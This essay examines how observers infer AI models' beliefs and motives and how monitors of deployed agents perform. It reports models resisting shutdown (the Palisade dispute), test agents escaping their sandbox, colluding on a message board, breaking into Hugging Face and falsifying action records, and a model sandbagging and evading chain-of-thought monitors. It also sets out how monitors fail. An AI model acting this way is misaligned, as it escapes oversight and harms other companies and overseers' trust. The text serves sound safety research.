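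The answers might also be coherent because all 16 prompts contain the same patient profile. A program that calculated each answer separately from the patient's age would give answers that rise and fall together, even though no single belief produced them all.

A further experiment partly answers this. Smolin and Wilder had two models, Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2, write five separate pieces of reasoning about each case. After each piece, the model stated a probability five times. About half of the variation in probabilities for the same case depended on which piece of reasoning came before. Answers also usually predicted one another better when they followed the same reasoning. The patient's profile can't explain this, because it never changed within a case. But the model could read the reasoning when it answered, so the belief may have been held in the text as much as in the model.

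The experiment therefore also affects whose belief an observer is measuring. Two copies of the same model can reach different conclusions about the same patient, which makes one copy's answer weaker evidence of what the other believes.

The method can only use cases in which all 16 answers were readable. This excluded few cases for most models, but it excluded 37% of Llama 3.1 70B's Werewolf cases. If that model's answers were least consistent in the cases where they were badly formatted, its true coherence is lower than its score.

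### When words and actions disagree

Other researchers have found much less agreement between what models say and what they do. In *Do Role-Playing Agents Practice What They Preach?*, Mannekote, Davies and colleagues (2025) used the Trust Game, in which one player receives $10 and decides how much to send to another. The second player receives triple that amount and chooses how much to give back. A language model first predicted how attributes such as age or education would affect the amount people send. It then played the first player as 50 different people, and the researchers compared its predictions with the amounts it sent.

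They ranked the groups for each attribute by the model's prediction and by the amount it sent when playing them. These are the median correlations between the two rankings over nine attributes, where −1 would mean that one ranking is the reverse of the other:

| What the model predicted | Gemma 2 27B | Llama 3.1 70B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is more trusting, without hearing about the game | 0.80 | 0.49 | 0.80 |
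| Who is more trusting, after reading the rules | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| How many dollars each group would send | 0.83 | 0.50 | 0.00 |

Reading the rules did not generally help. The predictions could also depend heavily on the question asked. For age, Llama 3.1 70B's predictions about trust were in the exact reverse order of its later behaviour when the prompt did not mention the game, but its predictions in dollars were in exactly the right order.

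Correlations for single attributes are poor evidence here, because some attributes have very few groups. Citizenship has two, so its correlation can only be 1 or −1, and random guessing would produce a correlation of 1 half the time. The medians are less erratic but still depend on only nine attributes.

The results don't necessarily contradict those of Smolin and Wilder. All three models are older than the ones that did best in the latent-belief study, where coherence rose with capability. The tasks also differ, since Smolin and Wilder compared a model's estimate with its own decisions about the same event, while Mannekote and colleagues compared its opinion of other people with its portrayal of them. A person might know that older people tend to be more generous and still forget to show it when playing a pensioner. Such a mismatch could come from poor acting as well as from an unstable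 belief.

Mannekote and colleagues also tried adding beliefs to the role-playing instructions. Some models became more consistent when reminded of their own earlier predictions, but models tended to become less consistent when given different beliefs to act on. This suggests that a simulated character won't always act on the belief its instructions assign to it.

### When words and internal states disagree

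A model's internals can also contain more information than its words convey. In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026) had three language models play games in which some facts were hidden, such as an opponent's card. Just before a model chose an action, they recorded the numbers in the middle of its network. They trained a probe, a simple formula that predicts the hidden fact from those numbers, and also asked the model directly about the fact.

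The five kinds of hidden fact were an opponent's fixed strategy, the ideal strategies for both players, an opponent's card in a form of poker, and the secret word and the secret player in a word game called The Chameleon. The probes did better than random guessing and than always giving the most common answer. They also did better than the models' own statements on every fact except the secret word. Sobotka and colleagues attribute that exception to the probe, which they had to build differently because the words have no natural order.

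The probes have an advantage in this comparison because they learn from many games labelled with the right answers, whereas the model has to answer without that help. Observer C, who consistently swapped the names of the motivations, would also lose to a trained probe despite knowing everything. A fairer test would use the same games to train a second formula that translates the model's verbal answers. If the gap disappeared, the model's words would have contained the information in a misleading form, and if it remained, they would have left something out.

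It is also unclear whether the information in the network counts as a belief. When Sobotka and colleagues altered the internal numbers to represent a different belief, the models' actions changed surprisingly little. The models also often failed to choose the best action given what the probe had found, partly because they favoured whichever action came first in the list. On the interpretationist view, a state counts as a belief only if it helps to predict what the model does.

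The probes did worse as the inference became more complicated. When an opponent was one of two types that differed in how often they chose each action, the probes for the larger models identified the type more than 75% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Accuracy fell when a model had to keep track of two kinds of round, and fell again when the model first had to work out how each type would play from the payoffs.

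This is compatible with Smolin and Wilder's finding that a stated probability is nearly as informative as all the other answers together. They measured how well a model's words predict its other answers, whereas Sobotka and colleagues measured how well words match the facts. A model's words and decisions could agree even if both reflect little of the information inside the network. Asking the model might then be a good way to predict its next decision, but examining the network would be a better way to learn the opponent's card.

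### Self-preservation or conflicting instructions

An observer usually needs to change the situation to find out why a model took a particular action, because neither a probe nor a table of answers shows this. A dispute in 2025 shows how this can work and where it is difficult. Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies dangerous behaviour in AI systems, reported that some language models had prevented a shutdown while working through a series of simple tasks, in some runs despite instructions to allow it.

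One explanation is that the models were trying to preserve themselves. Another is that they had conflicting instructions, to finish the tasks and to allow the shutdown, and prioritised finishing the tasks. Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind tested the second explanation by telling models clearly that allowing the shutdown mattered more than finishing the tasks. The models then stopped resisting.

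Palisade replied by testing more models and using more explicit instructions. The wording made a large difference, but some models still resisted shutdown at times. Resistance also depended on how strongly the prompt suggested that the model's survival was at stake. Palisade concluded that unclear instructions could not fully explain the resistance.

A third motive is possible, which is that a model might care about finishing its tasks more than about obeying instructions to stop. The three explanations predict different things:

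| Why the model resists | Instructions conflict | Shutdown clearly has priority | Shutdown comes after the last task |
|---|---|---|---|
| It is confused about which instruction matters more | Sometimes resists | Complies | Complies |
| It wants to finish the tasks | Resists | May still resist | Complies |
| It wants to keep running | Resists | May still resist | May still resist |

Clarifying the instruction tests whether confusion explains a model's resistance to shutdown, but not whether a model that still resists is trying to survive or only to finish its work. To find out, researchers could compare shutdowns during the tasks with shutdowns after the last one, when there is nothing left to finish.

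Compliance is also hard to interpret, because a model with a weak wish to keep running might still obey a clear order to allow a shutdown. The test by Rajamanoharan and Nanda is therefore good evidence that the models they studied had no wish to survive that was strong enough to override a clear instruction, but it can't rule out a weaker one.

Resistance to shutdown is hard to interpret when the prompt mentions survival. A model that wants to keep running should resist more when it learns that the shutdown is permanent, but so might a model that was trained on many stories about threatened machines and imitates them. Experimenters could help to distinguish the two by varying whether the shutdown is permanent and stating this in a routine technical note, without dramatic language.

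The number of runs also matters, since a model that complies in all 100 runs could still have a true resistance rate of about 3%.

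## What the figures mean for monitoring deployed AI agents

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability got out of their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company whose website hosts AI models and data sets. Nobody had asked them to. OpenAI then let outside researchers study what the agents had done and written. The researchers asked, among other things, why the agents did it, but they had no assigned profile or planted trait to check their answer against. People who monitor AI agents in ordinary use don't have one either.

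METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, judged that the agents seemed to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how their test was scored, rather than to steal the answers (*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026).

### The evidence about motive

Each agent had to break into a target program through one specified flaw and retrieve a secret code to prove it had done so. The test's designers estimate that 30 to 40% of these tasks are impossible. Agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat, and many of them found an improvised message board where they could work together. About 1,200 agents used the board, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

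The researchers could examine the agents' actions, more than 70,000 messages and files from the board, and about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' chains of thought. A chain of thought is the reasoning a model writes out before it acts.

The agents' actions alone make it unlikely that their main motive was to steal answers. Within hours of setting up the board, they had worked out how to produce the secret codes without using the specified flaw, so an agent that wanted only its code could have stopped there. But the agents had read a paper about the test, and believed that an automated scorer would read their transcripts and fail any agent that had obtained the code another way. They wanted to know how this scorer worked, and hoped to find clues at Hugging Face.

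That belief was false, since OpenAI had not set up any such check. As far as METR could tell, the agents could have got a perfect score by handing in their codes. An observer who knew this but saw only their actions might have concluded from the unused codes that the agents didn't care about passing and wanted access to other people's computers for its own sake. As with the buried gold, the observer would have got the motive wrong by assuming the agents had their facts right. The mistaken belief was visible in the agents' written reasoning.

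For a more detailed picture, METR had a language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, read the transcripts of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour and label every motive they expressed:

| Motive | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution to the task, or records of other agents' attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or login details | 66 |
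| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent, or a division of labour | 25 |
| Resetting the target program | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

At least 86 of the agents must have expressed both of the first two motives, so these labels hardly distinguish an interest in the scorer from an interest in solutions. GPT-5.6 Sol also assigned each agent a primary motive, which was the scorer for about 60% of them and solutions or other agents' records for about 30%. METR thought these two motives were often hard to tell apart, since an agent might want the records to see how the scorer had treated earlier attempts.

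OpenAI's own technical report puts more emphasis on the agents' search for solutions. It describes them as acting "in pursuit of their goal of solving the evaluation tasks" and as inferring that Hugging Face might host solutions. The two accounts are compatible if the agents ultimately aimed to pass and sought information about the scorer as a means to that. It is often hard to tell from behaviour whether an agent is pursuing something as an end or as a means, as with the traveller who mended carts to win trust.

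### What METR could not exclude

Some agents may have joined the attack to help the others. Several ran experiments for the board that were likely to make them fail their own task, and a sacrifice like that is usually good evidence of concern for others. But many of these agents believed their own task was already lost, so the sacrifice reveals less about their motivations. One that still had a large budget reasoned that its own utility was "maybe already near zero" before it agreed, and other agents had pressed it to go ahead.

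The agents may also have been acting out of obedience, treating the assignments they gave one another on the board as instructions. One researcher told METR that the agents' training had included collaboration with other agents in certain cases, but METR's agreement with OpenAI did not cover whether that explained the attack. Many agents had no clear idea how the attack would help them and just hoped to find something useful.

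The investigation found only rare and weak signs that agents wanted to hide their actions from people, as opposed to automated checks. METR warns that its searches could have missed stronger examples. It also did not study whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.

METR calls its answers preliminary and is less confident in them than in its findings about simpler incidents. The transcripts were so long that the researchers relied on GPT-5.6 Sol for most of the reading and had no time to check the motive labels in detail. About 5% of the agents involved were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol. METR found that the model often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about, so its summaries may have been too charitable.

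The researchers also couldn't experiment on the model behind the other 95%, because OpenAI had cut off access to it after the incident. So they couldn't change the situation to see what the agents did, as researchers had in the dispute over shutdown. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* describes the fuller inquiries METR wants, which could take weeks or months. Investigators would examine how agents might act under different circumstances and whether particular training runs had reinforced the misbehaviour.

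Nobody can calculate the accuracy of METR's judgement, because nobody knows the agents' true motives. The 60% is the share of agents that received a certain label, not a success rate. The 100 agents are also not independent cases, since most were copies of one model reading the same board in the same hour. A second team could label the same transcripts to see whether the labels were reproducible, but both teams might make the same mistake. Researchers could also try the labelling procedure on agents with planted objectives, although planted objectives may be easier to identify.

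### A monitor for ten thousand agents

The investigators already knew that something had gone wrong. But a monitor usually has to pick out a few dangerous agents from many harmless ones, so the base rate matters a great deal.

Suppose a company runs 10,000 agents, and 100 of them have a harmful aim. Its monitor catches 60% of the harmful agents and wrongly flags 5% of the rest:

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
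|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful aim | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| No harmful aim | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| Total | 555 | 9,445 | 10,000 |

Of the monitor's 555 alarms, 60 are correct, which is a precision of 10.8%, or about eight false alarms for every true one. Its accuracy is 94.7%, lower than the 99% that a monitor would achieve by never raising an alarm. Relative to that baseline, its chance-corrected accuracy is −4.35.

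The monitor is still useful. Before any alarm, the uncertainty about whether an agent is harmful is only 0.081 bits, because nearly all agents are harmless. The monitor removes 0.016 bits, about 20% of that uncertainty. An alarm raises the probability that an agent is harmful from 1% to 10.8%, and no alarm lowers it to 0.4%. Staff who examined all 555 flagged agents would find 60 harmful ones, compared with five or six among 555 agents chosen at random.

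Accuracy makes the monitor look worse than useless because it counts a false alarm and a missed harmful agent as equal errors. Staff investigate about nine alarms for each harmful agent they find. If stopping a harmful agent is worth more than the cost of nine investigations, the company should follow up every alarm. If an alarm automatically shuts an agent down, the company also has to count the cost of stopping 495 harmless agents.

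A company won't normally know how many of its agents are harmful, and the number of alarms is a poor guide. If none were harmful but the monitor had a false-alarm rate of 5.55% instead of 5%, it would also raise 555 alarms. To estimate how many are harmful, the company would have to know the false-alarm rate very precisely or investigate a sample of agents thoroughly enough to establish which were harmful.

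The 5% false-alarm rate is the share of harmless agents that the monitor flags at least once. If the monitor instead wrongly flagged 5% of individual actions, and its mistakes were independent, it would flag 98% of harmless agents that took 76 actions each, the average in the dungeon game.

METR's researchers encountered the same problem on a small scale when they searched all the transcripts for agents that had considered alerting a human to the cheating or the attack. Only three to six of the ten hits were genuine, a precision of 30 to 60%. None of those agents alerted anyone. The search's recall is unknown because nobody read all the transcripts to see what it had missed.

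An alarm also has to lead to the right decision. On June 27, two weeks before the attack, a security tool alerted OpenAI to unusual activity by agents in the same kind of test. Staff traced the activity to the test and its message board, and decided they didn't need to stop the run.

### A second alarm

The company could use a second monitor to check the 555 flagged agents. If it is as accurate as the first and its errors are independent of the first's, it will flag 36 of the 60 harmful agents and about 25 of the 495 harmless ones. An agent flagged by both then has a 59% probability of being harmful, but requiring both flags would miss 64 of the 100 harmful agents.

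If the second monitor repeats all the first one's mistakes, it flags the same 555 agents, and the probability that a flagged agent is harmful stays at 10.8%. Most real pairs of monitors would probably fall in between. For example, if the second monitor flagged 80% of the harmful agents among those 555 and half of the harmless ones, two alarms would raise the probability only to 16%.

Using the same language model for a second review can repeat the mistakes of the first. In one case that METR describes, an agent gave a malicious code change an innocent-sounding description. GPT-5.6 Sol's account did not make clear that this was deceptive. When METR asked the same model for a second review, it suggested that the first account might have made the behaviour sound too worrying.

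### What a laboratory score leaves out

Researchers often test monitors on equal numbers of harmful and harmless cases. The company's monitor would produce very different figures in such a test, even if it worked exactly as well:

| | Balanced test | In use |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful agents | 50% | 1% |
| Recall | 60% | 60% |
| Harmless agents flagged | 5% | 5% |
| Precision | 92.3% | 10.8% |
| Accuracy | 77.5% | 94.7% |
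| Accuracy of never raising an alarm | 50% | 99% |
| Share of information recovered | 28% | 20% |

Someone who reads only the laboratory report would expect more than nine out of ten alarms to be right. The monitor would also seem to have improved when the company started using it, if judged only by its accuracy.

Recall and the false-alarm rate can also change. The dungeon classifiers did much worse when a different language model played the characters, and companies replace their models every few months. Most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face were copies of a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release, so a monitor trained only on public models would have had to classify the behaviour of a model that was not in its training data. If switching to a new model halved the recall of the company's monitor and doubled its false alarms, the monitor would catch 30 harmful agents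 and wrongly flag 990 others, and its precision would fall to 2.9%.

A fixed list of motives may also omit the true one. A classifier that could choose only between following instructions, stealing answers and causing damage would have had no label for an agent trying to satisfy a scorer that did not exist. Adding "other" helps only if the classifier can detect when none of the other labels fit.

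An agent with a reason to appear harmless may act differently when it expects to be watched, so a monitor that does well on other agents may catch fewer of these.

For reasons like these, some evaluators rely more on real events than on test scores. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) describes an assessment that drew on reported incidents, the incentives that training creates and the companies' own experiments. METR gave little weight to benchmarks that measure how inclined a model is to misbehave. Reported incidents are real, but they are also a biased sample, because they include only the ones somebody noticed.

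### Actions compared with written reasoning

METR could say something about the agents' motives largely because the agents had written down their reasons. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) measures how much a monitor gains from reading such reasoning. It defines monitorability as a monitor's ability to predict properties of interest about an agent's behaviour. Monitorability depends on both the monitor and the agent, since a better monitor can extract more from the same text and some agents are harder to follow than others.

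The study uses 13 tests of three types:

- **Intervention.** The researchers change something in the agent's situation, and the monitor has to detect why the behaviour changed. For instance, it might have to tell whether the agent relied on a hint.
- **Process.** The agent solves a problem that has only a few valid solutions, such as a mathematical problem that requires certain theorems. The monitor has to identify the steps the agent took.
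- **Outcome.** The researchers can reliably check a property of the result, such as whether the agent cheated on a programming task, and the monitor has to predict it.

In almost every test, monitors that read the agent's chain of thought did much better than monitors that saw only its actions and final answers. Models that reasoned for longer were easier to monitor. Giving a monitor more time to think helped more when it could read the chain of thought.

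Some of the advantage of reading an agent's reasoning comes from the choice of tests. If an agent gives the same answer with or without a hint, a monitor that sees only the answer can't tell whether the agent used the hint. Actions would probably reveal more about an agent that deletes someone's files. Reasoning isn't always informative either. Monitorability was very low on one test of whether models' reasoning reveals that they are trying to please the user.

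The study reports its results as G-mean², usually defined as recall multiplied by the share of harmless cases that the monitor correctly leaves alone. The company's monitor would score 0.60 × 0.95 = 0.57, compared with zero for never raising an alarm and at most 0.25 for raising alarms at random. G-mean² is a fairer measure than accuracy because it doesn't depend on the base rate. For the same reason, it can't be used to predict what share of alarms will be right. The monitor would score 0.57 both in the laboratory, where its precision is 92.3%, and in use, where its precision is 10.8%.

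Researchers were already worried that this source of evidence might not last. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) called it a "new and fragile opportunity" in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, a paper written by researchers from several competing laboratories. Guan, Wang and colleagues warn in *Monitoring Monitorability*, the full paper behind OpenAI's study, that different training methods or larger models could weaken this evidence. At the time, OpenAI had examined two large training runs and found no serious decline.

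OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra is less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over what it writes in its chain of thought and is less likely to include anything incriminating there. When researchers pushed it to evade the monitors, it could deliberately underperform on tests without being caught, and it sometimes got past the monitors while carrying out sabotage tasks. OpenAI found no sign that Astra hides messages in ordinary-looking text, and thinks the risk may largely be limited to tasks that need little reasoning.

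OpenAI stresses that these findings come largely from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring. But the model's system card, which *Astra Is Hard to Monitor* quotes, also reports a decrease in monitorability in the standard tests. According to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, the card calls the decrease "substantial" and finds it across most output lengths. Models that reason at length are easier to monitor, but because the decrease also appears at similar lengths, shorter outputs are unlikely to explain all of it.

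The same overview reports that Astra is better behaved than GPT-5.6 Sol, with about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour in a simulation with more than 54,000 internal programming tasks. This figure alone doesn't show whether Astra misbehaves less or the monitor misses more. If an old model misbehaves 1,000 times and the monitor catches 60% of the cases, it raises 600 true alarms. A new model would produce 300 if it misbehaved half as often, but also if it misbehaved just as often and the monitor caught only 30%. OpenAI's other alignment tests also favour Astra, so a real improvement is plausible. Measuring its size would require checks that don't rely on the model's written reasoning, such as comparing what the agent was allowed to do with what it did.

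Future models may write down even less of their reasoning. Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new, more efficient AI architecture* (2026) describes concern about "looped" networks, which run calculations through the same layers several times and so can do more reasoning without writing it out. Several safety experts told the magazine that the design did not necessarily make Astra harder to monitor, but they feared that other companies would copy it and take it further, until nobody could read a model's reasoning at all. Outsiders can follow the trend because OpenAI has released much of its test material and added results for several earlier models.

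Records of actions are not completely reliable either. METR found that in about 7% of the transcripts, an agent had falsified parts of the record of its actions, although all the cases it saw were small tests. The agents showed no interest in falsifying their written reasoning, even though a scorer with the full transcript could have read it. In that incident, the reasoning may have been more reliable than the record of actions. With Astra, however, the reasoning has become less informative. A monitor that reads actions and one that reads reasoning will therefore tend to fail in different circumstances, so using both is better than using two monitors that read the same text.

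### Whether a monitor needs to know the motive

Such monitoring can't verify an agent's values, just as a person's good deeds can't rule out that they want to commit a robbery. An agent's written reasoning is also behaviour, so reading it can make one explanation much more likely than another but can't prove it.

The usual reply is that a monitor doesn't need to verify values, because its job is to predict or detect harmful acts. OpenAI's definition of monitorability fits this view, since it refers to properties of behaviour, not values. The Hugging Face incident also supports it. The agents had no permission to enter another company's systems, so a monitor could have stopped them without knowing whether they were looking for the scorer or for solutions. One agent wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." OpenAI claims that the guardrails in its public products would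 have classified the incident as unsafe, but it made this claim afterwards.

Predictions about acts are also easier to check than predictions about motives. Staff can usually establish afterwards whether an agent deleted a file or used a password without permission. This lets them calculate the monitor's precision from real cases, and estimate its recall by carefully examining a sample of the agents it didn't flag. Nobody can do this for motives, which is why METR's judgement has no accuracy figure.

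The reply is weaker when a harmful act is quick and can't be undone, because the monitor then has to recognise the danger while the agent is still doing things that are harmless in themselves. Reading a list of passwords may be part of an agent's job or the first step of a theft, depending on what the agent intends to do next. The monitor therefore has to infer something about the agent's plans, though it doesn't need a complete account of the agent's values.

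Motive also matters when staff decide what to change. In *Why Did My Model Do That*, Aditya and Gerson imagine a company that catches its programming agent putting a bug into the code that monitors it. The agent might be scheming against the company, or it might be confused or have made a mistake. The company needs to respond in every case, but scheming and confusion require very different responses.

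If the agents that attacked Hugging Face mainly wanted to satisfy the scorer, telling them that nothing would check their transcripts might have prevented the attack, though they would probably still have cheated by handing in the codes. If they mainly wanted genuine solutions, telling them this would have made no difference, and removing the impossible tasks would have helped more. Neither change would have stopped agents that joined in because others asked them to.

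Motive also matters when a company considers giving an agent new powers. A monitor may have an excellent record of predicting what the agent does with a test account, but that record doesn't cover what the agent would do with real money. As with the medical AI, opposite choices may still be possible in the new situation. A company can reduce the risk by extending access gradually and checking the agent's actions at each stage before moving to the next, but this works only if the company can still reverse whatever the agent does at that stage.
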